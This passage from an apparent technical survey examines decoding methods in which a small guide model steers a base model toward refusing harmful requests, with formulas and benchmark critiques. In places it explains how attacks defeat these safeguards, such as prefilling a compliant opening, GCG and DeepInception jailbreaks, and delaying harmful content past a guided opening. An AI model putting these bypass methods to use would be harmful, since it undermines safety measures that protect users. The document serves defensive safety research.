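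Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, and results were generally poor once the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad word from the guide makes the target uncertain again, so the guide steps in again and adds another bad word. In their example, the guide writes a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, and the rest of the calculation goes wrong.

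The correlation does not show that frequent intervention causes low scores, since hard questions would also produce both uncertainty and wrong answers. The team therefore tried ignoring the guide once it had supplied 15% of the tokens. Scores on GSM8K fell for all four pairs tested, for example from 54% to 46% when Qwen guided Gemma. Frequent intervention is therefore better understood as a symptom of a poor match than as the problem to fix. An operator can still measure it on a small sample before adopting a pair. The 20% mark is only a rough threshold, since Llama guiding Gemma scored 0.90 on the full XSTest set despite an intervention rate of 22.9%.

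Gan and colleagues also checked whether guides fail because they suggest words the target would never use. They measured how often the guide's token was among the target's top 50 and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark (coefficients ranged from −0.25 to 0.05). But with only nine pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

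### Blending the two predictions

Their own method, BlendIn, keeps Nudging's trigger but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of inserting the guide's word. When the target's top token has a probability below 0.4, the program computes a weight for the guide:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat{p}_g}{\hat{p}_b + \hat{p}_g} + \lambda\, P_b(t_g),\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Here $\hat{p}_b$ and $\hat{p}_g$ are the probabilities that the base model and the guide give to their own top tokens, $t_g$ is the guide's top token, and $P_b(t_g)$ is the base model's probability for that token. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.1, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program then mixes the probabilities for each token $w$ and takes the token with the highest result:

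$$P_{\text{blend}}(w) = \alpha\, P_g(w) + (1-\alpha)\, P_b(w)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guide gives a plus sign 35% and a minus sign 30%, while the base model gives them 10% and 30%. The weight $\alpha$ is about 0.55. The blend gives the plus sign about 24% and the minus sign 30%, so BlendIn writes the minus sign where Nudging would have inserted the plus.

Such reversals happen only when the competing tokens have similar probabilities. If each model gives the other's top token almost no probability, the blend picks the top token of whichever model is more confident. BlendIn only acts when the base model's confidence is below 0.4, so it will nearly always pick the top token of a fairly confident guide, much as Nudging does.

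On samples of 100 items, BlendIn's largest relative gain over Nudging was 50%, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, or five prompts. On the full set, the same pair of models scored 0.90 with both methods. Across nine comparisons on full test sets, six scores did not change and the other three rose by one or two percentage points, a relative gain of at most 4% and well within the margins of error.

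Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. A score of 0.10 on a sample and 0.90 on the full set suggests that XSTest was scored in two different ways. On the sample, the targets' instruct counterparts scored only about 0.15, while two of the small guides scored above 0.9. For Llama guided by Qwen, BlendIn scores 0.29 on GSM8K in the full-set evaluation, but 0.12 with the default settings in a separate full-set test of its settings. The evidence that guides vary in quality is more convincing than the evidence that blending solves the problem.

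### Acting only when the guide is confident

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, base the trigger on the guide's confidence instead of the target's. Their guide is a network with only 4 million parameters, taken from an earlier method called MARA. It reads the target's internal vector for the text so far and outputs only the probabilities of accepting and rejecting the target's proposed token. After a rejection, the program tries the target's next most probable token.

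MARA applies this check to every token, although the small network is close to undecided most of the time. The new method, TUSA, first computes how far the network is from a coin toss:

$$C_t = \ln 2 - H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$, and $H_t$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An even split gives $C_t = 0$, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.37. TUSA multiplies $C_t$ by a score from 0 to 1 that measures how rare the proposed token is in a large collection of documents. It lets the network intervene only when the product is high compared with its average over the previous ten tokens. As a result, common words such as "the" mostly go unchecked, and rarer words such as "trafficking" are checked more often.

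The team measured each result as the share of answer comparisons won minus the share lost, and a win required an answer to be both more helpful and more harmless. TUSA beat MARA in 14 of 15 results on safety benchmarks, by as much as 15.6 percentage points. The choice of tokens matters, because TUSA also beat a version that checked the same number of randomly chosen tokens, by an average of 6.0 to 12.2 points depending on the benchmark.

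On harmlessness alone, TUSA did worse than MARA in 9 of the 15 comparisons, including 8 of the 9 with Mistral models. The largest drop in harmlessness, 19.6 points, came with a 28.9-point gain in helpfulness. Skipping checks seems to have made the models more helpful partly by letting more harmful text through. TUSA was still safer than no guidance in most cases. It was not noticeably faster than MARA, because the target model's computation took about 94% of the running time.

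The five targets were Llama and Mistral instruct models, although Zhu and colleagues call them base models. The difference matters because TUSA's preference for rare tokens makes it less likely to help start a refusal, which usually opens with very common words such as "I" and "cannot". In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to create a deceptive online persona, and the reply begins "I can't assist with that request". TUSA checked nine tokens, including "assist", "deception" and "illegal", but neither of the first two words, so the target had begun refusing without help. An untuned base model might not do so, and the small network can only choose among tokens to which the target already assigns a high probability.

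### When the target is confident and harmful

Nudging and BlendIn rely on the base model being uncertain where it is about to go wrong. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-calibrated base model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. Even perfect calibration would not be enough for safety. Harmful text usually continues in a harmful way, so a base model can be correctly confident about the next word of a bomb recipe.

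Suppose that after a harmful request a target gives "Sure" a probability of 80%. With a threshold of 0.4, the program accepts the word without consulting the guide. This happens even if the guide would have refused 99% of the time, so a better guide would not change the result.

This probably happens less often with a plain request to an older base model. The model could start its answer in many ways, such as with "Answer:", a number or another question, so its top token tends to have a low probability and the guide supplies the first word. That would explain why Nudging improved safety on just-eval-instruct.

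The danger is greater once an answer has begun. Lyu and colleagues found that, after the opening of a harmful answer, two Llama base models gave the next token an average probability of around 0.5, which is above Nudging's usual threshold. An attacker who supplies the first words of the answer, or asks the model to begin with "Sure, here is", could therefore get the target past the point where the guide would have intervened. Fine-tuned specialists may be at risk even without an attack if their training has made them confident in answering every question in their field.

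These arguments give reason to expect the problem, but they don't measure it. The tests of Nudging and BlendIn did not report how confident the target model was when it began a harmful answer, though this would be simple to record. Newer methods still use the same kind of trigger. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, for example, describes inserting words where the target's entropy is high, on the assumption that uncertainty indicates misalignment. By contrast, the safeguard in Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich's *SAFENUDGE* steers the text when a jailbreak is in progress.

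### Watching for disagreement

A trigger can also compare the two models directly. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used Qi and colleagues' recipe to train a small guide to refuse even after an answer has started harmfully. The guide drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model checks them. For every seven tokens of output, the program computes a match ratio, the share of tokens that the guide drafted and the combined prediction accepted. The two models mostly agree on harmless questions, but on harmful ones the large model may comply while the guide refuses, which lowers the ratio.

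The ratio determines how the program combines the models. In both modes, each candidate token $x$ gets the score

$$F(x) = P_M(x) + \alpha\,\big(P_m(x) - P_M(x)\big)$$

where $P_M$ is the target's probability and $P_m$ is the guide's. While the ratio is high, $\alpha$ is 0.3 for Llama-2 targets, and the candidates are mainly tokens that both models rank highly. When the ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, $\alpha$ rises to 0.8 and the top ten tokens of either model become candidates. (The paper's pseudocode has this switch the wrong way round.)

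In an invented example, the target gives "Sure" 95% and "I" 1%, while the guide gives "Sure" 2% and "I" 90%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, "Sure" scores 0.67 and "I" scores 0.28. With $\alpha = 0.8$, "Sure" scores 0.21 and "I" scores 0.72, so the program writes "I". Nudging would not have acted here, because the target was almost certain of "Sure".

Wang and colleagues tested this by forcing the targets to begin with 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the share of harmful results and the GSM8K scores. The "retrained" columns are for copies of the target that had the same safety training as the guide.

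| Target | Harmful, unguided | Harmful, guided | Harmful, retrained | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided | GSM8K, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4% | 5.5% | not reported | 32.3% | 26.5% | not reported |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 10.3% |

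The guides had only about 1 billion parameters, yet they prevented most of the harmful continuations and reduced mathematical performance less than retraining did. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of false refusals on XSTest, as judged by a language model, rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. Because the guide's drafts spare some of the large model's computation, the method also cut the time per token by 8% for Vicuna and 29% for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

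This is the best evidence here that a guide can correct a target that is already committed to a harmful answer. But it comes entirely from chat models, and the target and guide must share a vocabulary. Disagreement between the two is also an imperfect sign of harm. A small guide that is bad at arithmetic will also disagree with its target on arithmetic, which may explain why Llama-2-13B-Chat lost nearly six points on GSM8K.

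Another weakness is that the program starts in the mode that favours the target and cannot switch until it has written seven tokens, so a confident target can complete the opening of a harmful answer first. The method then relies on the guide's special training in how to recover, and ordinary instruct models mostly lack that training. It would be safer to use an ordinary guide from the first token, however confident the target is. *ALIGNBEAM* describes a method of this kind, which blends the two models' predictions without waiting for uncertainty.

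## How can a guide from another model family steer the opening of an answer?

Models usually start to refuse in the first few words of an answer, so a guide can control only those words and leave the rest to the target. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) did this for chat models under attack, using a guide that shared the target's vocabulary. AlignBeam (Chawla and colleagues) extends the idea to base models and to guides from other model families.

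### SafeDecoding and the first two tokens

Xu and colleagues noticed that refusal words often remain among a model's likely tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds. In one attack on Vicuna-7B, "Sure" was by far the most probable opening, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" still ranked near the top. Their method makes the refusal words more likely.

The guide is a copy of the target, further trained to refuse. The team gave the target 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that were clear refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on at most 72 of them. The fine-tuning took less than a minute. The copy is a poor assistant by itself because it also refuses harmless requests. Vicuna's copy scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.70 for the original model.

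For each of the first two tokens, the program compares the top $k$ tokens of both models and increases $k$ until the two lists share at least five. Only shared tokens can be chosen. The program scores them with a formula that Wang and colleagues later reused in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*: the target's probability plus $\alpha$ times the difference between the guide's probability and the target's. Here $\alpha = 3$. In an invented example, the target gives "Sure" 80% and "I" 5%, while the guide gives them 5% and 85%. "I" then scores 2.45 and "Sure" scores −1.45. Because $\alpha$ is above 1, the formula pushes the scores past the guide's own probabilities. After two tokens, the target continues alone.

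On Vicuna-7B, this cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, from 100% to 4%. The success rate of another jailbreak, DeepInception, fell from 100% to zero. Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed almost the same, at 6.63, and time per token rose by only 7%.

The method did much less for Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama-2-7B. Attack success on AdvBench fell only from 90% to 66%, and the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues needed a special system prompt to get any refusals from Dolphin for training the guide, and an untuned base model could pose the same problem. The rule about shared tokens could also prevent a refusal, since it excludes a refusal word that the target ranks low whenever five other tokens qualify first.

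Controlling two tokens is not always enough either. The model refused and then complied with the request in 31 of 250 answers, or about one in eight, although Xu and colleagues call this rare.

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the tuned copy with a 1.1-billion-parameter guide for Llama-2-13B-Chat. A high $\alpha$ made the target much worse at arithmetic, but a low one did not protect it from forced harmful openings, so their own method switches between two modes. Both methods work only if the guide and target share a vocabulary, which rules out most pairs from different developers.

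### Translating the guide's tokens

AlignBeam gets around the vocabulary problem by passing tokens through ordinary text. The guide in the main experiments is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which receives the request in its chat format with a two-line safety prompt. A base model used as the target receives the request as a question followed by a blank answer. For each guided token, the program does the following:

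1. Both models predict the next token.
2. The program converts the guide's 50 most likely tokens into text.
3. The target's tokeniser cuts each piece of text into the target's own tokens.
4. If a piece becomes a single token $w$, the program gives it the score $\alpha\,p_{\text{guide}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{target}}(w)$.
5. The program rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

The score rearranges SafeDecoding's formula, but at the default weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ the result lies halfway between the two models rather than beyond the guide.

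About 12% of the guide's tokens split into two or more target tokens when the models come from different families. By default, AlignBeam drops these tokens. One variant uses the first piece of each split token. Another keeps only one-to-one matches, which, as described, is the same as the default. The two variants gave almost identical results. Dropping tokens probably does little harm to refusals, because common words such as "I" and "sorry" are single tokens in most English vocabularies.

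Translating one piece at a time can also leave the target with text split in a way that did not occur in its training. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, OLMo2-1B gives the token " world" a probability of 3% after "Hello". If the text has already been split after "Hello wor", the model gives the remaining "ld" only about 0.05%. Their byte-level method avoids this problem but slows down the whole answer. AlignBeam translates only the opening, so the problem has fewer chances to occur.

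### Only the guide's top 50 tokens can be chosen

The procedure scores only the tokens on the guide's list, so it cannot choose any other token, however high a probability the target assigns it. In this invented example, "Sure" is not among the guide's top 50 tokens after a harmful request. The last two columns show scores before rescaling.

| Token | Target | Guide | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
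|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | not in top 50 | excluded | excluded |
| "The" | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| "To" | 8% | 5% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| "I" | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 11.5% |
| "Sorry" | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 2.9% |

"I" scores highest even when the guide's weight is only 0.1. If "Sure" were allowed, it would score at least 54% at that weight and easily beat "I". The weight therefore understates the guide's influence. Even at $\alpha = 0$, the target would have to choose from the guide's list, although Chawla and colleagues write that the guide adds no signal there.

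This makes AlignBeam better suited to base models than SafeDecoding. The target doesn't need to rank refusal words highly, and even if it gives "Sure" a high probability, that word won't be chosen if the guide gives it a very low one. But a small guide's list may also lack a good word for a specialist answer.

It is unclear how often the list excludes harmful openings. At $\alpha = 0.1$, Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.2% of AdvBench requests, far fewer than at higher weights, so the restriction alone probably does not cause most of the effect. A test at $\alpha = 0$ would measure the restriction's effect directly.

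### Three openings and a judge

The program starts three candidate answers, one from each of the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each by repeatedly adding the top token from the blended predictions until the opening is six tokens long. The target model then completes all three without the guide.

A judge model, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rates each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the program returns the one with the lowest rating. Chawla and colleagues also set a threshold of 2.5 for an acceptable rating, but it never changes the choice because the program returns the lowest-rated answer even if none passes.

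In the conference abstract of *ALIGNBEAM*, the judge chooses one opening before the target model continues it, whereas the algorithm in the full paper rates complete answers. Choosing early would save a lot of computation, but the judge would have only a few words to assess.

The program also limits the target's continuation to 26 tokens if an opening contains a standard refusal phrase, because base models tend to make things up after a refusal. This limit should also leave less room for the model to comply after refusing. Some of AlignBeam's safety may therefore come from cutting answers short.

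### Results on general-purpose base models

The table gives string-match refusal rates before and after guidance, with the same 3-billion-parameter guide each time.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% → 94.4% | 16.4% → 87.3% | 91.9% → 95.8% |
| HarmBench-Standard | 15.0% → 79.6% | 9.6% → 71.9% | 61.7% → 80.8% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 8.1% → 79.0% | not reported | 37.1% → 71.0% |
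| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% → 61.4% | 9.8% → 58.0% | 39.5% → 63.4% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | 13.3% → 19.7% | not reported | 16.1% → 20.9% |

With a guide from another developer, the Llama models refused harmful requests much more often. The 70B model's refusal rates rose by 48 to 71 percentage points, even though it has over 20 times as many parameters as its guide. All three models also refused more harmless requests.

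The judged-safe rate on AdvBench rose from 52.5% to 98.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 46 points, compared with a gain of 77 points when safety was measured by string matching. The judged-safe rate started higher because incoherent answers count as safe. Few harmful answers remain on this test by either measure.

The 79.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench-Contextual needs some caution, because it comes from only 62 prompts and two other random seeds gave 72.6% and 64.5%. On AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined, the three runs ranged only from 90.1% to 90.8%.

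The other is WildJailbreak, where refusals rose by only 6.4 points. Chawla and colleagues blame the short guided opening, since a disguised request can lead to harmful text much later in the answer. However, a mathematics model guided for 20 tokens gained only 3.5 points on the same test. The guide may fail to recognise many disguised requests, in which case guiding more tokens would not help. Testing the guide alone on these prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

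### How many tokens need guidance?

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of guided tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. They used a weight of 0.85 for this test, so the results for six tokens differ slightly from those above.

| Guided tokens | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 17.5% | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| 0, three candidates and judge | 30.4% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
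| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% |

Almost all of the gain comes from guiding the first three tokens. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model will usually complete a refusal once it has the opening words, since three tokens are about enough for "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The test didn't include one or two guided tokens, so it doesn't show whether guiding two, as SafeDecoding does, would have been enough.

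The curve also depends on string matching. A guide that reliably produced "I'm sorry" would score well after three tokens, whatever the target wrote next. The high judged-safe rates with six tokens suggest that this was not a big problem for Llama-3.1-8B.

Evidence from a different setting also suggests that the opening of an answer matters for safety. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) studies systems in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. To save time, the large model accepts some tokens it would not have chosen. Accepting these tokens weakened its resistance to jailbreaks sooner and faster than it reduced its usefulness. The paper attributes the difference to the early tokens and proposes a defence that corrects them. An attacker can respond by delaying the harmful part of an answer until after the corrected opening. The paper tests such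 an attack, though its reviewers considered the evaluation limited. AlignBeam has the same potential weakness, and Chawla and colleagues did not test attacks designed to exploit it.

Raising the weight $\alpha$ increases refusals only up to about 0.5. With six guided tokens, AdvBench refusals rose from 41.2% at a weight of 0.1 to 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5, then stayed about the same at 0.75. HarmBench-Standard followed the same pattern. Once the guide's preferred word is usually chosen, adding weight has little further effect.

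### Does the choice of guide matter?

To test the effect of guide size, Chawla and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B-Base with instruct guides of 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. On AdvBench, the two guides gave similar refusal rates, 99.2% and 97.7%. On HarmBench-Standard, the larger guide gave a much higher rate, 94.6% against 70.7%. The smaller guide also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

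On WildJailbreak, by contrast, refusals were more common with the small guide (32.2%) than with the large one (24.9%). The small guide may refuse more readily in general rather than be better at detecting disguised harm.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the guide's calibration, or how accurately it separates harmful from harmless requests, matters more than its size. Their test can't show this because the larger guide was also better calibrated. Separating the two effects would require comparing guides of the same size with different safety training.

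String matching can completely miss a guide's effect because of how the guide phrases refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guided Llama-3.1-8B, the string-match refusal rate on AdvBench was only 7.1%, lower than without guidance, even though the judged-safe rate was 99.6%. String matching misses most of this model's polite refusals, so it can't be used to compare guides with different refusal styles.

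The guide's prompt also matters. On HarmBench-Standard, Llama-3.1-8B's string-match refusal rate was 80.2% when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had its usual two-line safety prompt and 66.5% when it had none. The judged-safe rate fell from 91.6% to 82.6%, so most of the effect remains without a prompt, but the loss is not negligible. A 45-line prompt gave the same judged-safe rate as the short one but a string-match refusal rate of only 66.5%, probably because it changed the wording of the refusals.

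### What an untuned guide can do

Chawla and colleagues also replaced Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the untuned base model of the same size. If safety tuning caused the effect, most of the effect should have disappeared. The table compares this test with others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Setting | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| Three candidates and judge, no guided tokens | 30.4% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
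| Untuned guide | 69.4% | 52.1% | 35.2% |
| Tuned guide | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% |
| Tuned guide, no judge | 97.9% | 81.4% | 63.6% |

The untuned guide still raised AdvBench refusals by 52 points, and tuning it added another 25. Chawla and colleagues attribute the 52-point increase to beam search, their name for generating several candidates and keeping the best one. They say beam search and the guide's tuning each account for roughly half of the gain.

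The other rows don't fit this explanation. Using three candidates and a judge without guided tokens raised AdvBench refusals only to 30.4% and HarmBench-Standard refusals by less than four points. Even the 30.4% may include some help from the guide, because AlignBeam normally chooses each candidate's first token from the blended predictions.

If a model refuses 17.5% of the time and its three candidates are independent, at least one will be a refusal in about 44% of cases, so even a perfect judge could not reach the measured 69.4%. AlignBeam's candidates are not independent, because the program makes them start with different tokens, but the measured 30.4% is no evidence that this helps.

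Without the judge, the program returned whichever of the three candidates had the highest blended score. Refusals rose slightly on all three test sets, so with a tuned guide, choosing among candidates does not increase refusals. Chawla and colleagues report that the judge's main benefit is fewer refusals of harmless requests.

The most likely explanation for the rest of the gain is that the untuned Qwen model was itself a source of refusals. The experiments did not test this, but there are good reasons to suspect it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a tuned model, to write some of the pretraining data, and other instruct models to filter and balance it. Readers commenting on *Base LLMs refuse too* quote a similar passage from the report on the earlier Qwen2 models, whose pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The post also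 reports that an even older untuned Qwen model often refused harmful requests.

The safety prompt could be another source. If the untuned guide received the same two-line prompt as the tuned one, the prompt may have made a refusal more likely. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to its own safety prompt, but a Qwen base model trained on instructions might.

An older base model with few refusals in its training text would make a better control. Another control would be Llama-3.1-8B guiding itself, with the same plain prompt in both roles. The blend would then leave the relative probabilities of its top 50 tokens unchanged, so any gain would have to come from the candidates and the judge. Until someone runs such a test, the 69.4% supports the claim that some base models can act as safety guides more than it supports beam search.

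### Comparison with other logit methods

Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with proxy-tuning, SafeDecoding and contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that have a much higher probability under one model than under another. The target was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and all the guides share its vocabulary, so none of the methods needed translation. The table gives judged-safe rates.

| Guide and method | AdvBench | HarmBench-Standard | HarmBench-Contextual | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
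|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 47.3% | 40.3% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| 7B, AlignBeam | 100.0% | 98.2% | 87.1% | 77.3% | 35.1% |
| 7B, contrastive decoding | 98.3% | 95.8% | 90.3% | 70.5% | 31.3% |
| 7B, proxy-tuning | 97.5% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 70.2% | 31.5% |
| 7B, SafeDecoding | 96.7% | 87.4% | 72.6% | 63.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.5B, AlignBeam | 98.5% | 80.2% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 38.6% |
| 0.5B, contrastive decoding | 91.0% | 63.5% | 38.7% | 52.5% | 25.1% |
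| 0.5B, proxy-tuning | 91.0% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| 0.5B, SafeDecoding | 81.9% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 53.9% | 27.2% |

AlignBeam has the highest rate in nine of the ten comparisons, and its lead is much larger with the small guide. But the proxy-tuning result for the 7B guide is hard to interpret. The untuned model that proxy-tuning subtracts is here the target itself, so at full strength the two cancel:

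$$s_{\text{target}} + (s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}) = s_{\text{tuned}} \quad\text{when}\quad s_{\text{base}} = s_{\text{target}}$$

Hayase and colleagues use the same identity to explain why proxy-tuning should work, since a small pair only has to approximate the difference that tuning the large model would make. A pair of the same size gives that difference exactly. As long as both copies of the base model receive the same prompt, the result is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it requires running three models instead of one.

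If Chawla and colleagues used full strength, then AlignBeam's 98.2% on HarmBench-Standard beat the instruct model's own 88.6%, perhaps with help from the safety prompt. They list $\alpha = 0.5$ for the whole comparison, however, and do not state the strength of the offset. At half strength, the formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{target}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{tuned}}$$

which is only halfway to the instruct model. AlignBeam would then have beaten a deliberately weakened version of proxy-tuning. The instruct model's scores on the same prompts would show which of these happened.

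SafeDecoding may have been at a similar disadvantage. Xu and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 3$ and a guide trained specifically to refuse, while this comparison used ordinary instruct guides. At a weight of 0.5, SafeDecoding would average the two models' probabilities instead of amplifying the guide's differences from the base model.

The results for the 0.5B guide are more useful because the offset no longer reduces to the instruct model. On HarmBench-Standard, AlignBeam scored 80.2% and proxy-tuning 62.3%, though the strength of the offset is still uncertain. Restricting the choice to the guide's top 50 tokens may explain part of AlignBeam's lead, since it rules out any harmful opening token that isn't among them, whereas a small offset can be outweighed if the target gives that token a high probability.

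A second comparison, on Qwen3-8B-Base, gave similar results. AlignBeam raised the judged-safe rate on HarmBench-Contextual by 25.8 points, while top-$k$ contrastive decoding (a version limited to the most likely tokens) raised it by 11.3 and proxy-tuning by 4.9. Proxy-tuning computes a new offset for every token from the text so far, which contradicts Chawla and colleagues' suggestion that both it and top-$k$ contrastive decoding subtract a fixed "unsafe direction" at each token.

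### The cost in time

With its default settings, AlignBeam took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long per answer as the target alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average time rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. About 69% of the time was spent completing the three candidates and 30% generating the blended tokens. Guiding more tokens therefore adds fairly little time. In the depth test, the slowdown was 4.8 times with three guided tokens and 5.8 times with twenty.

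Chawla and colleagues measured a similar slowdown for proxy-tuning, 4.9 to 5.4 times, but they ran it with three candidates too. Liu and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 2.4 times for a 13B target with a single answer. The comparison therefore shows that AlignBeam is no slower than proxy-tuning when both write three answers, but it doesn't show that proxy-tuning is normally this slow.

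A setting that needs less compute uses one candidate, three guided tokens and no judge. It takes about twice as long as the target alone and, according to Chawla and colleagues, keeps about 80% of the safety gain. The loss is surprising because, in separate tests, removing the judge and reducing the guided tokens from six to three each lost no more than a few points.

The setting that needs less computation should also compare better on long answers. The safety tests limited answers to 150 tokens, so guiding even a few tokens took a noticeable share of the computation. In a 1,000-token answer, a short guided opening would add very little to the total if the program wrote only one candidate. With three candidates, the target would still write every answer three times.

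## Is the instruct model a sound upper bound?

Most papers in this field compare a guided model with its instruct counterpart. The two share the same pretraining, so the instruct model's score estimates how the base model would score if it were tuned instead of guided. Gan and colleagues call this score "the upper bound for alignment effectiveness", and Chawla and colleagues use the term similarly. But an instruct model reflects one developer's choices of data and training methods, and another method can do better.

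### Working out the gap closed

Liu and colleagues turn the comparison into a percentage:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{guided} - \text{base}}{\text{instruct} - \text{base}}$$

The scale runs from 0%, where guidance has changed nothing, to 100%, where the guided model matches the instruct model. The published figure for proxy-tuned Llama-2-70B, 88.1%, is an average over five tests. The result for each test isn't given, but it can be calculated from the published scores.

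| Test | Base | Guided | Instruct | Calculation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 84.3 / 86.7 | 97% |
| GSM, solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 22.4 / 42.2 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −67.4 / −67.4 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 16.9 / 26.0 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 31.2 / 25.7 | 121% |

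These five results average 87.3%, slightly below the published figure. The average makes the method look more consistent than it is, because the 121% on open questions offsets part of the shortfall in arithmetic. Capping each result at 100% lowers the average to 83.1%. Extra truthfulness does not help someone who needs a model for arithmetic, so the separate results are more useful than either average.

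AlignBeam allows a similar calculation for Llama-3.1-8B. Chawla and colleagues do not calculate the gap closed, so the last two columns show the result of applying the formula to their judged-safe rates.

| Test set | Base | Guided | Instruct | Calculation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 45.8 / 47.3 | 97% |
| HarmBench-Standard | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 42.5 / 46.1 | 92% |
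| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% | 39.4 / 48.7 | 81% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 27.5 / 45.2 | 61% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% | 8.6 / 40.7 | 21% |

The instruct reference is very useful for interpreting AlignBeam's 30.1% on WildJailbreak. The instruct version of the same model reaches 62.2%, so AlignBeam's lower score can't only be due to disguised requests being too hard for a model of this size. Ordinary tuning achieves a lot that AlignBeam does not.

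An average would again hide this. The simple average of the five results is 70%, but pooling all 2,504 prompts gives 56%, because more than half of them come from WildJailbreak. The 61% for HarmBench-Contextual is also very uncertain. With only 62 prompts, the guided score has a margin of error of about ten points, which alone would allow anything from about 40% to 80%.

The formula becomes even less stable when the base model is already safe. Qwen3-8B-Base has a judged-safe rate of 95.6% on AdvBench. If its instruct version scored 99.8%, as Llama's does, the gap would be 4.2 points, and a one-point change in the guided score would move the result by 24 percentage points.

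### When the instruct model scores too low

A guided model can beat its instruct counterpart. In Fei and colleagues' tests of reasoning and knowledge, the Llama-2-70B and OLMo-7B base models both outperformed their instruct versions when guided with Nudging. OLMo averaged 40.8%, compared with 39.2% for its instruct model, which means Nudging closed 116% of the gap between the base and instruct models.

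Sometimes tuning makes a model worse at a task, and then the formula gives nonsense. On GSM8K, the OLMo base model solved 18.8% of the problems and the instruct model only 14.1%. Nudging raised the base model to 24.2%, which was the best result of the three, but the gap closed is

$$\frac{24.2 - 18.8}{14.1 - 18.8} = -115\%$$

A method that lowered the base model's score to 14.1% would get 100% under the formula. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, Nudging raised the base model's score from 35.0% to 71.1%, but the formula gives about −1,640% because the instruct model scored 32.8%, lower than the base model.

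The instruct model can also score poorly because of formatting. On Fei and colleagues' last-letters puzzle, Llama-3-70B's instruct version scored 2.7%, below the base model's 34.0%, because it wrote the letters in capitals. When the team ignored case, the instruct model's score rose to 94%. Almost any method would look better than instruction tuning if the upper bound were 2.7%, whereas 94% would be hard to match.

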